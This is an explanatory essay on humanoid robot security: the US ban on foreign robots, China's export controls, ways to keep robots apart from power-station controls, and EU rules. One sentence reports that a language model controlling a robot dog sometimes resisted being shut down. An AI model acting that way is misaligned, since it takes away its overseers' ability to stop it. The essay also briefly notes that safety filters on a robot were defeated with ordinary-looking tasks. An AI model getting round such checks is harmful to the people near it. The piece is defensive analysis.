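In testimony to Congress, Michael Robbins, who leads the Association for Uncrewed Vehicle Systems International, compared a compromised laptop with a compromised robot. Someone who breaks into a laptop can steal files and perhaps reach other computers. Someone who breaks into a humanoid can also make it walk into a person. But an intruder with a stolen password could do the same with an American robot, so the comparison supports security rules for all robots better than a ban on foreign ones. Robbins speaks for an industry association, and American robot makers stand to gain if Chinese rivals leave the market.

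Xiang Ligang, a Chinese telecoms analyst, replied that the American motive was competition. A good deal of evidence supports this. The exceptions depend on moving production to the United States, and the ban covers robots from allies whose governments are unlikely to hijack American robots. Policy Gradients' *Did the FCC just ban foreign robots*, which supports the measure, calls it primarily a security action but acknowledges that it also works as industrial policy. Chinese firms shipped 97% of the world's humanoids in the first three quarters of 2026, according to The Straits Times' *China curbs humanoid robot exports over security concerns* (2026), so keeping out their new models removes most of the competition.

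Unitree's software has real flaws, whatever Washington hopes to gain from them, so Xiang's argument does not make the robots any safer. Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* notes that officials also pointed to the growing use of robots to monitor and guard critical infrastructure, where a takeover could do more damage than in a home. The commercial motive shows more clearly in the ban's lack of a test that robots from any country could pass or fail. A measure concerned only with security would presumably have included one.

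The United States has already tried something closer to that for cars. A Commerce Department rule targets connected vehicles with links to China or Russia and treats the software separately from the hardware that connects the car. According to Sidley, the prohibitions start with model year 2027 for software and 2030 for connectivity hardware. The rule still depends on origin, but it applies to the parts an outsider would use to reach the vehicle. Officials borrowed some of the rule's definitions for robots but did not adopt this approach.

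### China's export licences

On 30 November 2026 China's Commerce Ministry and customs authority announced that exporters would need licences for some legged robots from 29 December. Global Times' *China to impose export controls on certain legged robots* (2026), from a state-run newspaper, lists the criteria for walking robots:

- a weight of at least 80 kilograms with batteries, or 65 without
- stable operation at 55°C or above, or at -30°C or below
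- radio or satellite communication
- a top speed of at least 20 kilometres an hour
- a range of at least 15 kilometres
- a jump of at least 60 centimetres
- the ability to climb an obstacle at least 30 centimetres high

The newspaper states that meeting any one of these criteria is enough. If so, the radio criterion alone would cover almost every humanoid on sale, including the 35-kilogram G1, which has Wi-Fi. That seems too broad, because UBTECH, a Chinese humanoid maker, said the rules would not directly affect its business, and The Straits Times describes them as covering some of the country's most advanced robots. UA.News groups radio communication with operation at extreme temperatures, which suggests that a robot must meet several criteria together. Honor's robots in the Beijing half-marathon would have met at least two, since the fastest averaged about 26 kilometres an hour over 21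 kilometres.

The controls also cover powerful joints, software and technical knowledge. The software includes platforms that divide work between a robot and remote servers, and the technical knowledge includes methods for coordinating robot swarms. It is unclear whether an ordinary update to a robot abroad would count as a software export. If it did, the Chinese government could decide whether the maker may send a security patch to a robot in Texas.

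The ministry said the robots could serve military purposes such as reconnaissance and bomb disposal. Rediff's *China Imposes Export Controls On Walking Robots* (2026) quotes Song Zhongping, a Chinese military expert, as adding that buyers could modify humanoids into lethal weapons. Bloomberg's report in The Straits Times instead presents the export controls as retaliation for the American ban. Both motives are plausible. Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University sees the move as part of a wider pattern in which China controls technologies that its firms play a key role in producing.

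The American ban protects American robot makers' home market, but the Chinese controls could raise their production costs. A company that had to replace a Chinese set of actuators with a non-Chinese one would pay about $36,000 more per robot at Morgan Stanley's average prices. Buying American actuators would help the company pass the domestic-content test, but the added cost would make its humanoid harder to sell.

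### What the ban does about the three dangers

The ban does almost nothing about collusion, because it sets no conditions on how companies train the models in their robots or on how American robots exchange messages.

The ban also does not stop a faulty update from an American maker, and it might make such a failure larger. If only a few domestic makers remain, each will probably have a bigger fleet, so one mistake will reach more of the robots in use. The ban would reduce the total damage only if it also kept the number of robots down.

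The ban helps prevent takeover by criminals or other strangers only where it keeps an insecure robot off the market. It would have kept out a new Unitree model with the UniPwn flaw, but it does not secure the robots already in American homes and laboratories. An American company could put the same Bluetooth key in every robot and still get FCC authorisation, because the Covered List involves no test for that mistake. Power stations and water works that use older or American robots still need to design their networks to keep the robots separate from the plant controls.

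The ban does more to reduce the risk from foreign governments' power over robot makers. A government can order a company on its territory to hand over customers' data or send out a harmful update, which would carry the maker's genuine signature. With fewer new foreign models on sale, fewer American robots will depend on such companies as the old ones wear out. This is the best security argument for the ban, and it doesn't depend on Unitree's programming mistakes.

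A ban on foreign-made robots only works if it also keeps out robots that depend on foreign servers. A Chinese company could design a robot in Hangzhou, assemble it in Ohio from mostly American parts and send its updates from Hangzhou. The July measure would probably treat that robot as domestic. It would treat a robot made in South Korea as foreign, even if the owner controlled every update and the robot never contacted a server outside the United States.

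## Keeping robots apart from critical infrastructure

The American import ban applies to robots based on where they come from, but the owner's setup of a power station or waterworks determines what a robot can reach inside it. Plant engineers have kept controllers apart from office computers for decades, and most of their methods also work for robots. These methods work less well for humanoids, which have hands and can use the switches that engineers installed for people.

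### The argument for separation

The argument for keeping robots away from the controls of critical infrastructure has four premises.

1. A coupling lets an intruder or a fault in one system reach the other.
2. Makers will not rid humanoids of exploitable flaws in the next few years.
3. Someone who controls a power station or a water works can do far more harm than someone who controls a robot.
4. A robot can do nearly all its useful work in such a place without sending commands to the controls.

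If these are true, operators should not give robots any link that can carry commands to the controls, and should limit every other link to what the job requires.

Attackers have already used connections between networks to reach industrial control systems. In December 2015, they used stolen passwords to get from the office networks of three Ukrainian electricity distributors into the systems that run the grid. They opened circuit breakers remotely and cut off power to about 225,000 customers. Crews restored it within hours, largely by driving to substations and closing the breakers by hand. A robot connected to both networks would have offered attackers a similar route. WaterISAC, which shares security warnings among water utilities, warns in *CISA and Partners Publish Guidance on the Principles for the Secure Integration* (2025) that attackers are increasingly targeting operational technology.

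The record of Unitree's robots supports the premise about flaws, and a plant operator can hardly assume that another maker's untested robot is secure.

The harm an intruder could do varies from plant to plant. If a pump stops at a village water works with a day's supply in its tank, the staff have hours to notice. A large turbine can wreck itself in seconds if its protection fails, so keeping robots separate matters much more at a plant that has one.

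The premise about useful work holds for a robot that photographs gauges or carries tools, but it is weaker for one that a plant buys to operate valves. Such a robot may not need a network link to the controls because it can turn the valves by hand, but this creates the same danger.

This limit would still allow robots to connect to the internet. A robot could upload video to its maker every night, as long as it had no way to send commands to the plant.

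### A hundred robots and one server

Suppose a company owns 100 robots, and each has a 1% chance of being compromised in a given year, independently of the others. On average, the company loses one robot a year. It has a 63% chance of losing at least one, but only about a 1 in 13 million chance of losing ten or more. The chance of losing all 100 is 0.01 to the 100th power, which is effectively zero.

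Now suppose the robots are secure except that they all get their software from one update server, which has a 1% chance of being compromised each year. The company still loses an average of one robot a year, but each year it has a 99% chance of losing none and a 1% chance of losing all 100 at once.

Whether 100 robots are lost together or one at a time matters only if losing them together is worse. If the only damage is the price of replacing each robot, say $13,500, the average bill is the same either way and an insurer could spread the cost. If the robots guard a power station, losing one leaves 99 still working, but losing all 100 at once could let an intruder move freely around the site.

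Electricity grids face the same problem. Continental Europe's grid keeps enough reserve to cover the sudden loss of 3,000 megawatts. Losing one 5-kilowatt home solar inverter makes no difference, but 600,000 of them switching off together would use up the whole reserve. The FCC's *Addition of Foreign-Produced Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices* (2026) quotes a government finding that the weaknesses of connected inverters compound as more of them join the grid.

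The 1% figures are assumptions, and the real ones may well differ from each other. A maker can guard one server better than a customer can guard 100 robots in corridors. Disconnected robots also get their security fixes late, which might raise the risk to each of them. The last row of the table assumes that the risk triples:

| Arrangement | Average loss per year | Chance of losing at least one | Chance of losing ten or more | Chance of losing all 100 |
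|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent robots, 1% each | 1 | 63% | 1 in 13 million | Practically none |
| Ten groups of ten, each with its own server at 1% | 1 | 10% | 10% | Practically none |
| One shared server at 1% | 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Independent robots with late fixes, 3% each | 3 | 95% | Under 0.1% | Practically none |

On these assumptions, disconnecting the robots triples the average loss compared with the shared server, but cuts the chance of a loss of ten or more by over 90%. The shared server is probably the better choice for robots that clean offices, but near plant controls it makes sense to accept more small losses to reduce the risk of a very large one.

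Dividing the fleet into groups makes some loss more likely but limits the damage from any one server to ten robots. This works only if the groups share no other weakness. A flaw like UniPwn, in which every unit has the same Bluetooth key, would expose all ten groups at once. It would also make the "independent" robots in the first and last rows much less independent than they look.

### Barriers and what they stop

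IEC 62443, a series of international standards for the security of industrial control systems, divides a site's network into zones of equipment with similar security needs. Data may pass between zones only through controlled crossings called conduits. A robot might have its own zone, with one conduit to a maintenance server and none to the turbine. The standards describe four levels of protection, ranging from protection against casual misuse to protection against skilled attackers with large resources, so an operator can require stronger protection for a conduit near the turbine than for one near the canteen.

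Network zones prevent an intruder who has compromised the robot from exploring the rest of the site. They do not stop the intruder from misusing connections that the operator allows between zones, and they weaken over time if staff open temporary connections for contractors and forget to close them.

A one-way gateway is a stricter kind of crossing, with a light source at one end of an optical fibre and only a light detector at the other, so no stolen password or software error can make data flow backwards. Most network software needs the recipient to confirm each message, so a computer on the sending side has to supply the confirmations. The gateway also sends extra data so that the receiving side can repair errors without needing the data sent again.

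A one-way gateway from the plant to the robot could supply gauge readings while making it impossible for the robot to send anything back. If the gateway were installed in the opposite direction, it would protect the robot but leave the plant exposed to data from it.

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) recommends something close to the plant-to-robot arrangement for AI systems in general. CISA, the American cybersecurity and infrastructure agency, wrote it with eight other agencies from the United States and six allied countries. The guidance advises plants to push data out to the AI system instead of letting the system reach in to get it, and to use one-way transfer for data that goes to business networks.

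Running the models on the robot removes the need for a constant link to a data centre, which a remote intruder could use to reach the robot. It does not protect against instructions spoken to the robot or written on a sign in front of its camera. CISA tells operators to ask vendors whether their products work on site or without continuous internet access, and to insist on being able to switch off AI features.

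Isolated robots also need a way to receive updates. Staff can download each update to a separate computer, check the maker's digital signature, try it on a single robot for a week and then carry it to the others. A harmful update would pass both checks if the maker had signed it and it stayed inactive for a month.

A crossing can be limited to a short list of commands. Instead of free text, the robot's zone might accept only "go to inspection point 12", "take a photograph", "return" and "stop". Surve and colleagues recommend this kind of check at every interface inside a humanoid, covering who may send a message, what it may contain and whether the action stays within safe bounds. The list would block "open the valve" but not a harmful use of permitted commands, such as sending 20 robots to the same fire exit. Researchers have already defeated safety filters on a G1 with tasks that looked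 ordinary.

### A stop that no update can remove

Elon Musk, whose company Tesla makes the Optimus humanoid, proposed a stop mechanism on the robot itself in an interview that TED (2022) recorded on 6 April. In the transcript in Musk Words' *A future worth getting excited about* (2022), he calls for a chip with read-only memory (ROM), whose contents the manufacturer fixes. The chip would be one "that cannot be updated over the air", and the robot would stop if anybody told it to. Quartz reported that Musk was already implementing the chip, but in the transcript he says only that such features will be important.

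Quartz also quotes him as saying that people could outrun the robot and most likely overpower it. That safeguard depends on the robot model, and the fastest humanoids now run 100 metres in under nine seconds.

Musk raised the subject again in November 2023, in a conversation with Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister. According to The Irish News (2023), he asked what would happen if robots got a software update one day and were "not so friendly any more", and called for an off switch that would put them into a "safe state".

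Software updates are a risk because anyone who can send one the robot accepts can change almost everything the robot does. An update can't change instructions stored in read-only memory (ROM), but a safety chip that runs from ROM protects people only if it controls the power to the motors. If it only sends a stop command to the main computer, altered software there can ignore it.

Speech is also an awkward choice for a permanent safeguard. The chip would need a built-in speech recogniser, and if it misheard certain accents, the maker could not correct it without replacing the chip. In a turbine hall loud enough that staff wear ear protection, the robot might not hear them at all. If anyone can stop the robots, a prankster with a loudspeaker could halt a whole warehouse, though that risk is probably worth accepting near dangerous equipment.

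A simpler version is a red button that opens a relay and cuts the power without relying on software. This works well for a robot arm bolted to the floor, but a humanoid may fall over when it loses power, and an 80-kilogram robot might land on the person who pressed the button. ISO, the international standards organisation, is drafting a safety standard for robots that need active control to stay balanced. According to its summary, these robots could become unstable without power.

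Safety engineers distinguish between cutting a machine's power at once and bringing it to a controlled stop first. A controlled stop usually suits a humanoid better. Pressing the stop button could make the balance controller lower the robot to its knees, while a separate hardware timer cuts the power two seconds later, whatever the controller has done. An intruder who had altered the balance controller would have two more seconds of control before the robot dropped. Someone standing next to it could still get hurt, so the button should also work from a few metres away.

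Researchers have reported that a language model controlling a robot dog sometimes resisted being shut down. This is another reason to keep the stop circuit where no model can change it.

Physical safeguards rely on people to use them properly. In 2017, attackers at a Saudi petrochemical plant reached the safety controllers, which are meant to shut the process down in an emergency. The controllers had a key switch that could block changes to their programs, but somebody had left it in the position that allowed changes. The attackers' software contained errors and set off a shutdown, which led to the software's discovery.

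### One humanoid in a power station

A humanoid in a gas-fired power station might walk a fixed round each night, photograph gauges, listen for worn bearings and bring tools to the maintenance crew. The station could connect it in three ways.

A fully connected robot joins the plant's network and keeps a link to its maker. It can log in to a control console to compare the gauges with the plant's own readings. An intruder who steals a password from the maker, through a careless employee or a weak server, can take over the robot and send any command its console login allows. If the engineers gave the robot an ordinary operator's account to save time, those commands may include stopping the turbine.

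With a controlled crossing, the robot has its own zone. The plant sends it gauge readings through a one-way gateway, and the robot sends its photographs to a maintenance server that cannot reach the controllers. Staff check updates before installing them. The stolen password no longer gives access to the robot, so the intruder would need to get a harmful update past the staff or attack from nearby.

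An intruder who managed this could still send false photographs. The crew might leave an overheating bearing alone after seeing a picture of a cool one. CISA suggests training staff to check AI output against other evidence, such as vibration and temperature sensors and their own senses. The check only helps if the robot cannot alter the sensors' readings, which is a good reason to keep the robot from writing to the plant's records.

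If the robot has no connection, its models run on board, and staff use a memory stick to carry its photographs out and bring updates in. A remote intruder has no live route to the robot but could still reach it in stages through an infected stick.

| What an intruder could reach | Full connection | Controlled crossing | No connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot, from another country | Yes, with a stolen password | Only through an update that staff accept | Only through an infected update or memory stick |
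| The robot, from beside it | Yes, if its radio or speech system has a flaw | Yes, with the same flaw | Yes, unless staff remove the radio and secure its speech system |
| The turbine's controller, over the network | Yes, within the limits of the robot's login | No, unless someone has set up the crossing wrongly | No |
| Live pictures from abroad | Yes | No, unless the maintenance server passes them on | No |
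| Switches within the robot's reach | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The controlled crossing removes most of what the intruder gains from full connection. Removing the connection entirely brings a smaller further improvement and creates a lot of work for the staff. Neither design addresses the problem in the last row.

### When the robot can press the switch

An intruder who controls a humanoid robot can make it walk to a panel and press a turbine's emergency stop, even if the robot's network zone has no connection to the turbine. Other industrial computers cannot do this, so a network plan that works for them may give plant operators false confidence about humanoids.

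Surve and colleagues call humanoids "perimeter-less assets" because they work outside secured facilities, where people can walk up to them. A robot in a power station poses a different problem because it is already past the fence and guards. The local panels often have weak protection or none, because their designers assumed that anyone standing at them had permission.

The robot could also use its hands to bypass the network's barriers. It could plug an infected memory stick into a control computer or run a cable between two network zones. Its cameras could read a password on a note stuck to a screen. Today's robots would probably struggle to plug in the memory stick, but pressing a large push button is much easier.

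Plants therefore need rules about where a robot may go and what it may touch. The obvious ones are to keep it out of control rooms, fit locked covers over critical switches and require an escort when it works nearby. Doors need particular care because the definition of operational technology that CISA uses includes fire controls and systems that control physical access, so a robot that unlocks doors by radio is already linked to such technology. It would be safer for a person to open the door, or for the lock to accept the robot's badge only during its scheduled rounds.

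Some plants require two people for a dangerous action, such as turning two keys that are too far apart for one person to reach both. Two robots from the same fleet would satisfy the wording of this rule but defeat its purpose. If two people each have an independent 1% chance of acting for an intruder, the chance that both do is 0.01%. If one server controls both robots and has a 1% chance of being compromised, the chance that both robots are compromised through it is also 1%. Under a two-person rule, an entire fleet should count as one person, or robots should be excluded altogether.

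The cheapest answer may be to buy a less capable robot. A station that only needs photographs of gauges can use a camera on wheels, which cannot turn a key. The case for a humanoid depends on jobs that need hands, where it could also do the most damage.

### What separation costs

If a robot has no update link, staff have to patch it by hand. If each installation takes 20 minutes, a fleet of 100 needs about 33 hours of work per update, or 400 hours a year if the maker issues one every month. Busy staff will be tempted to skip some updates, which would leave the robots open to attack from nearby, as the offline robot in Shanghai was. Installing signed updates on a fixed schedule would solve most of this problem, but the plant has to pay for the staff time.

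Remote help is harder to replace. At the opening of Tesla's diner in Los Angeles, an Optimus robot serving popcorn under remote control froze, and Electrek reports that visitors heard it had lost its connection. A humanoid that needs a distant operator for the hard parts of its job will freeze too whenever the plant blocks the link. The plant could put the operator in the building and use a local network with no route to the internet. This would cost more than an operator in a low-wage country, but a power station already employs people around the clock.

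Shared learning can continue with a delay. A robot can send recordings out through a one-way gateway, and the maker can return an improved model on a disk some weeks later. The content of the recordings may be a bigger obstacle than the delay. CISA lists network diagrams, equipment inventories and safety information among the data most valuable to attackers, and a robot that films every corridor would collect some of the same information. A cautious plant might refuse to export the recordings even if the gateway worked perfectly.

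Air gaps also fail in practice. Stuxnet, a worm discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, whose controls were not connected to the internet. It could spread through infected USB drives, and it hid the damage by showing operators normal readings. The attackers had unusual resources, so little can be inferred about how often ordinary criminals could do this. But the case is strong evidence that equipment behind an air gap still needs monitoring.

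These objections are strongest against cutting every link. They are a much weaker reason to give a robot access to a controller, because the robot can receive security patches and remote help without that access. A plant with competent network staff would probably do better with a controlled connection than with an air gap that people break whenever they need an update. A small waterworks with no such staff may be safer without the robot.

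### Guidance and law

According to CISA's guidance, language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for operational technology. CISA also advises plants to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a human is in the loop, and to be able to return to conventional automation or manual operation if the AI fails. Ukraine's crews relied on their manual skills to close their breakers in 2015, and CISA warns that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose such skills.

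Humanoids fit awkwardly into the guidance's layout, which arranges a plant's systems in levels, from sensors and motors at the bottom to business computers at the top. Simple predictive models typically run at the lower levels and language models at the business levels. A humanoid combines a language model with motors, so an error in interpreting a sentence can become a movement beside the machinery without passing through the levels in between. An operator would do well to treat the whole robot as an untrusted device from the business network, even when it is working next to the plant's machinery.

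The guidance is voluntary. Several companies that sell network security products contributed to it, but its main advice, to keep AI from connecting into the plant's network, can be followed without buying from any of them.

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023, sets binding rules that cover robots and apply from 20 January 2027. Makers must design a machine so that connecting another device to it, directly or remotely, does not create a hazard. The control system must also withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attacks that could lead to danger. When a mobile machine works autonomously under a remote supervisor, the regulation allows the supervisor only to stop the machine, start it or move it to a safe position. This narrow list of commands applies only to supervision in autonomous mode, and the regulation does not forbid teleoperation.

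The EU's Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 covers most products with software and a data connection. From 11 December 2027, makers may not sell them with known exploitable vulnerabilities and must normally provide security fixes for at least five years. The act also covers remote services that a product needs in order to work. It could therefore have applied to the Bluetooth key that Unitree put in every robot and to the cloud service that later handed out separate keys to strangers. Since September 2026, makers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively using and give a first warning within 24 hours.

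The act favours automatic security updates, switched on by default where that suits the product, with a way for users to opt out. This is sensible for a household robot whose owner would never install a patch, but a power station should probably opt out and install the updates manually. Neither EU law specifies which network the station should put the robot on, because both mainly regulate products and the companies that make or sell them.

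Makers also need a technical standard for stopping a balancing robot safely. According to the proposal published by BSI, the British standards body, existing standards for industrial robots and driverless trucks did not cover machines that can fall over. ISO had a working draft in June 2025, and by June 2026 it was consulting national experts on a committee draft. The next version needs approval from at least 75% of the members voting, and a final vote follows (ISO, 2026). *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*, by Novanta, a supplier that takes part in the work, describes a three-year timetable that began in July 2025 and so would end in mid-2028.

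The Machinery Regulation will therefore probably apply for about a year and a half before the standard is ready. DIN's German project page, *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability*, shows that standards bodies plan to adopt the same text in Europe. Until the standard is ready, each maker has to work out its own way to show that its humanoid stops safely, and buyers will have trouble comparing the results.

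The ISO draft excludes some of the hardest cases, including nuclear environments and robots whose speed and direction are entirely under an operator's control. A separate standard covers robots outside industry, and ISO lists its revision as a final draft. The gas-fired station could use the balancing-robot standard once it is finished, but a nuclear station would still have to write its own rules for a humanoid.
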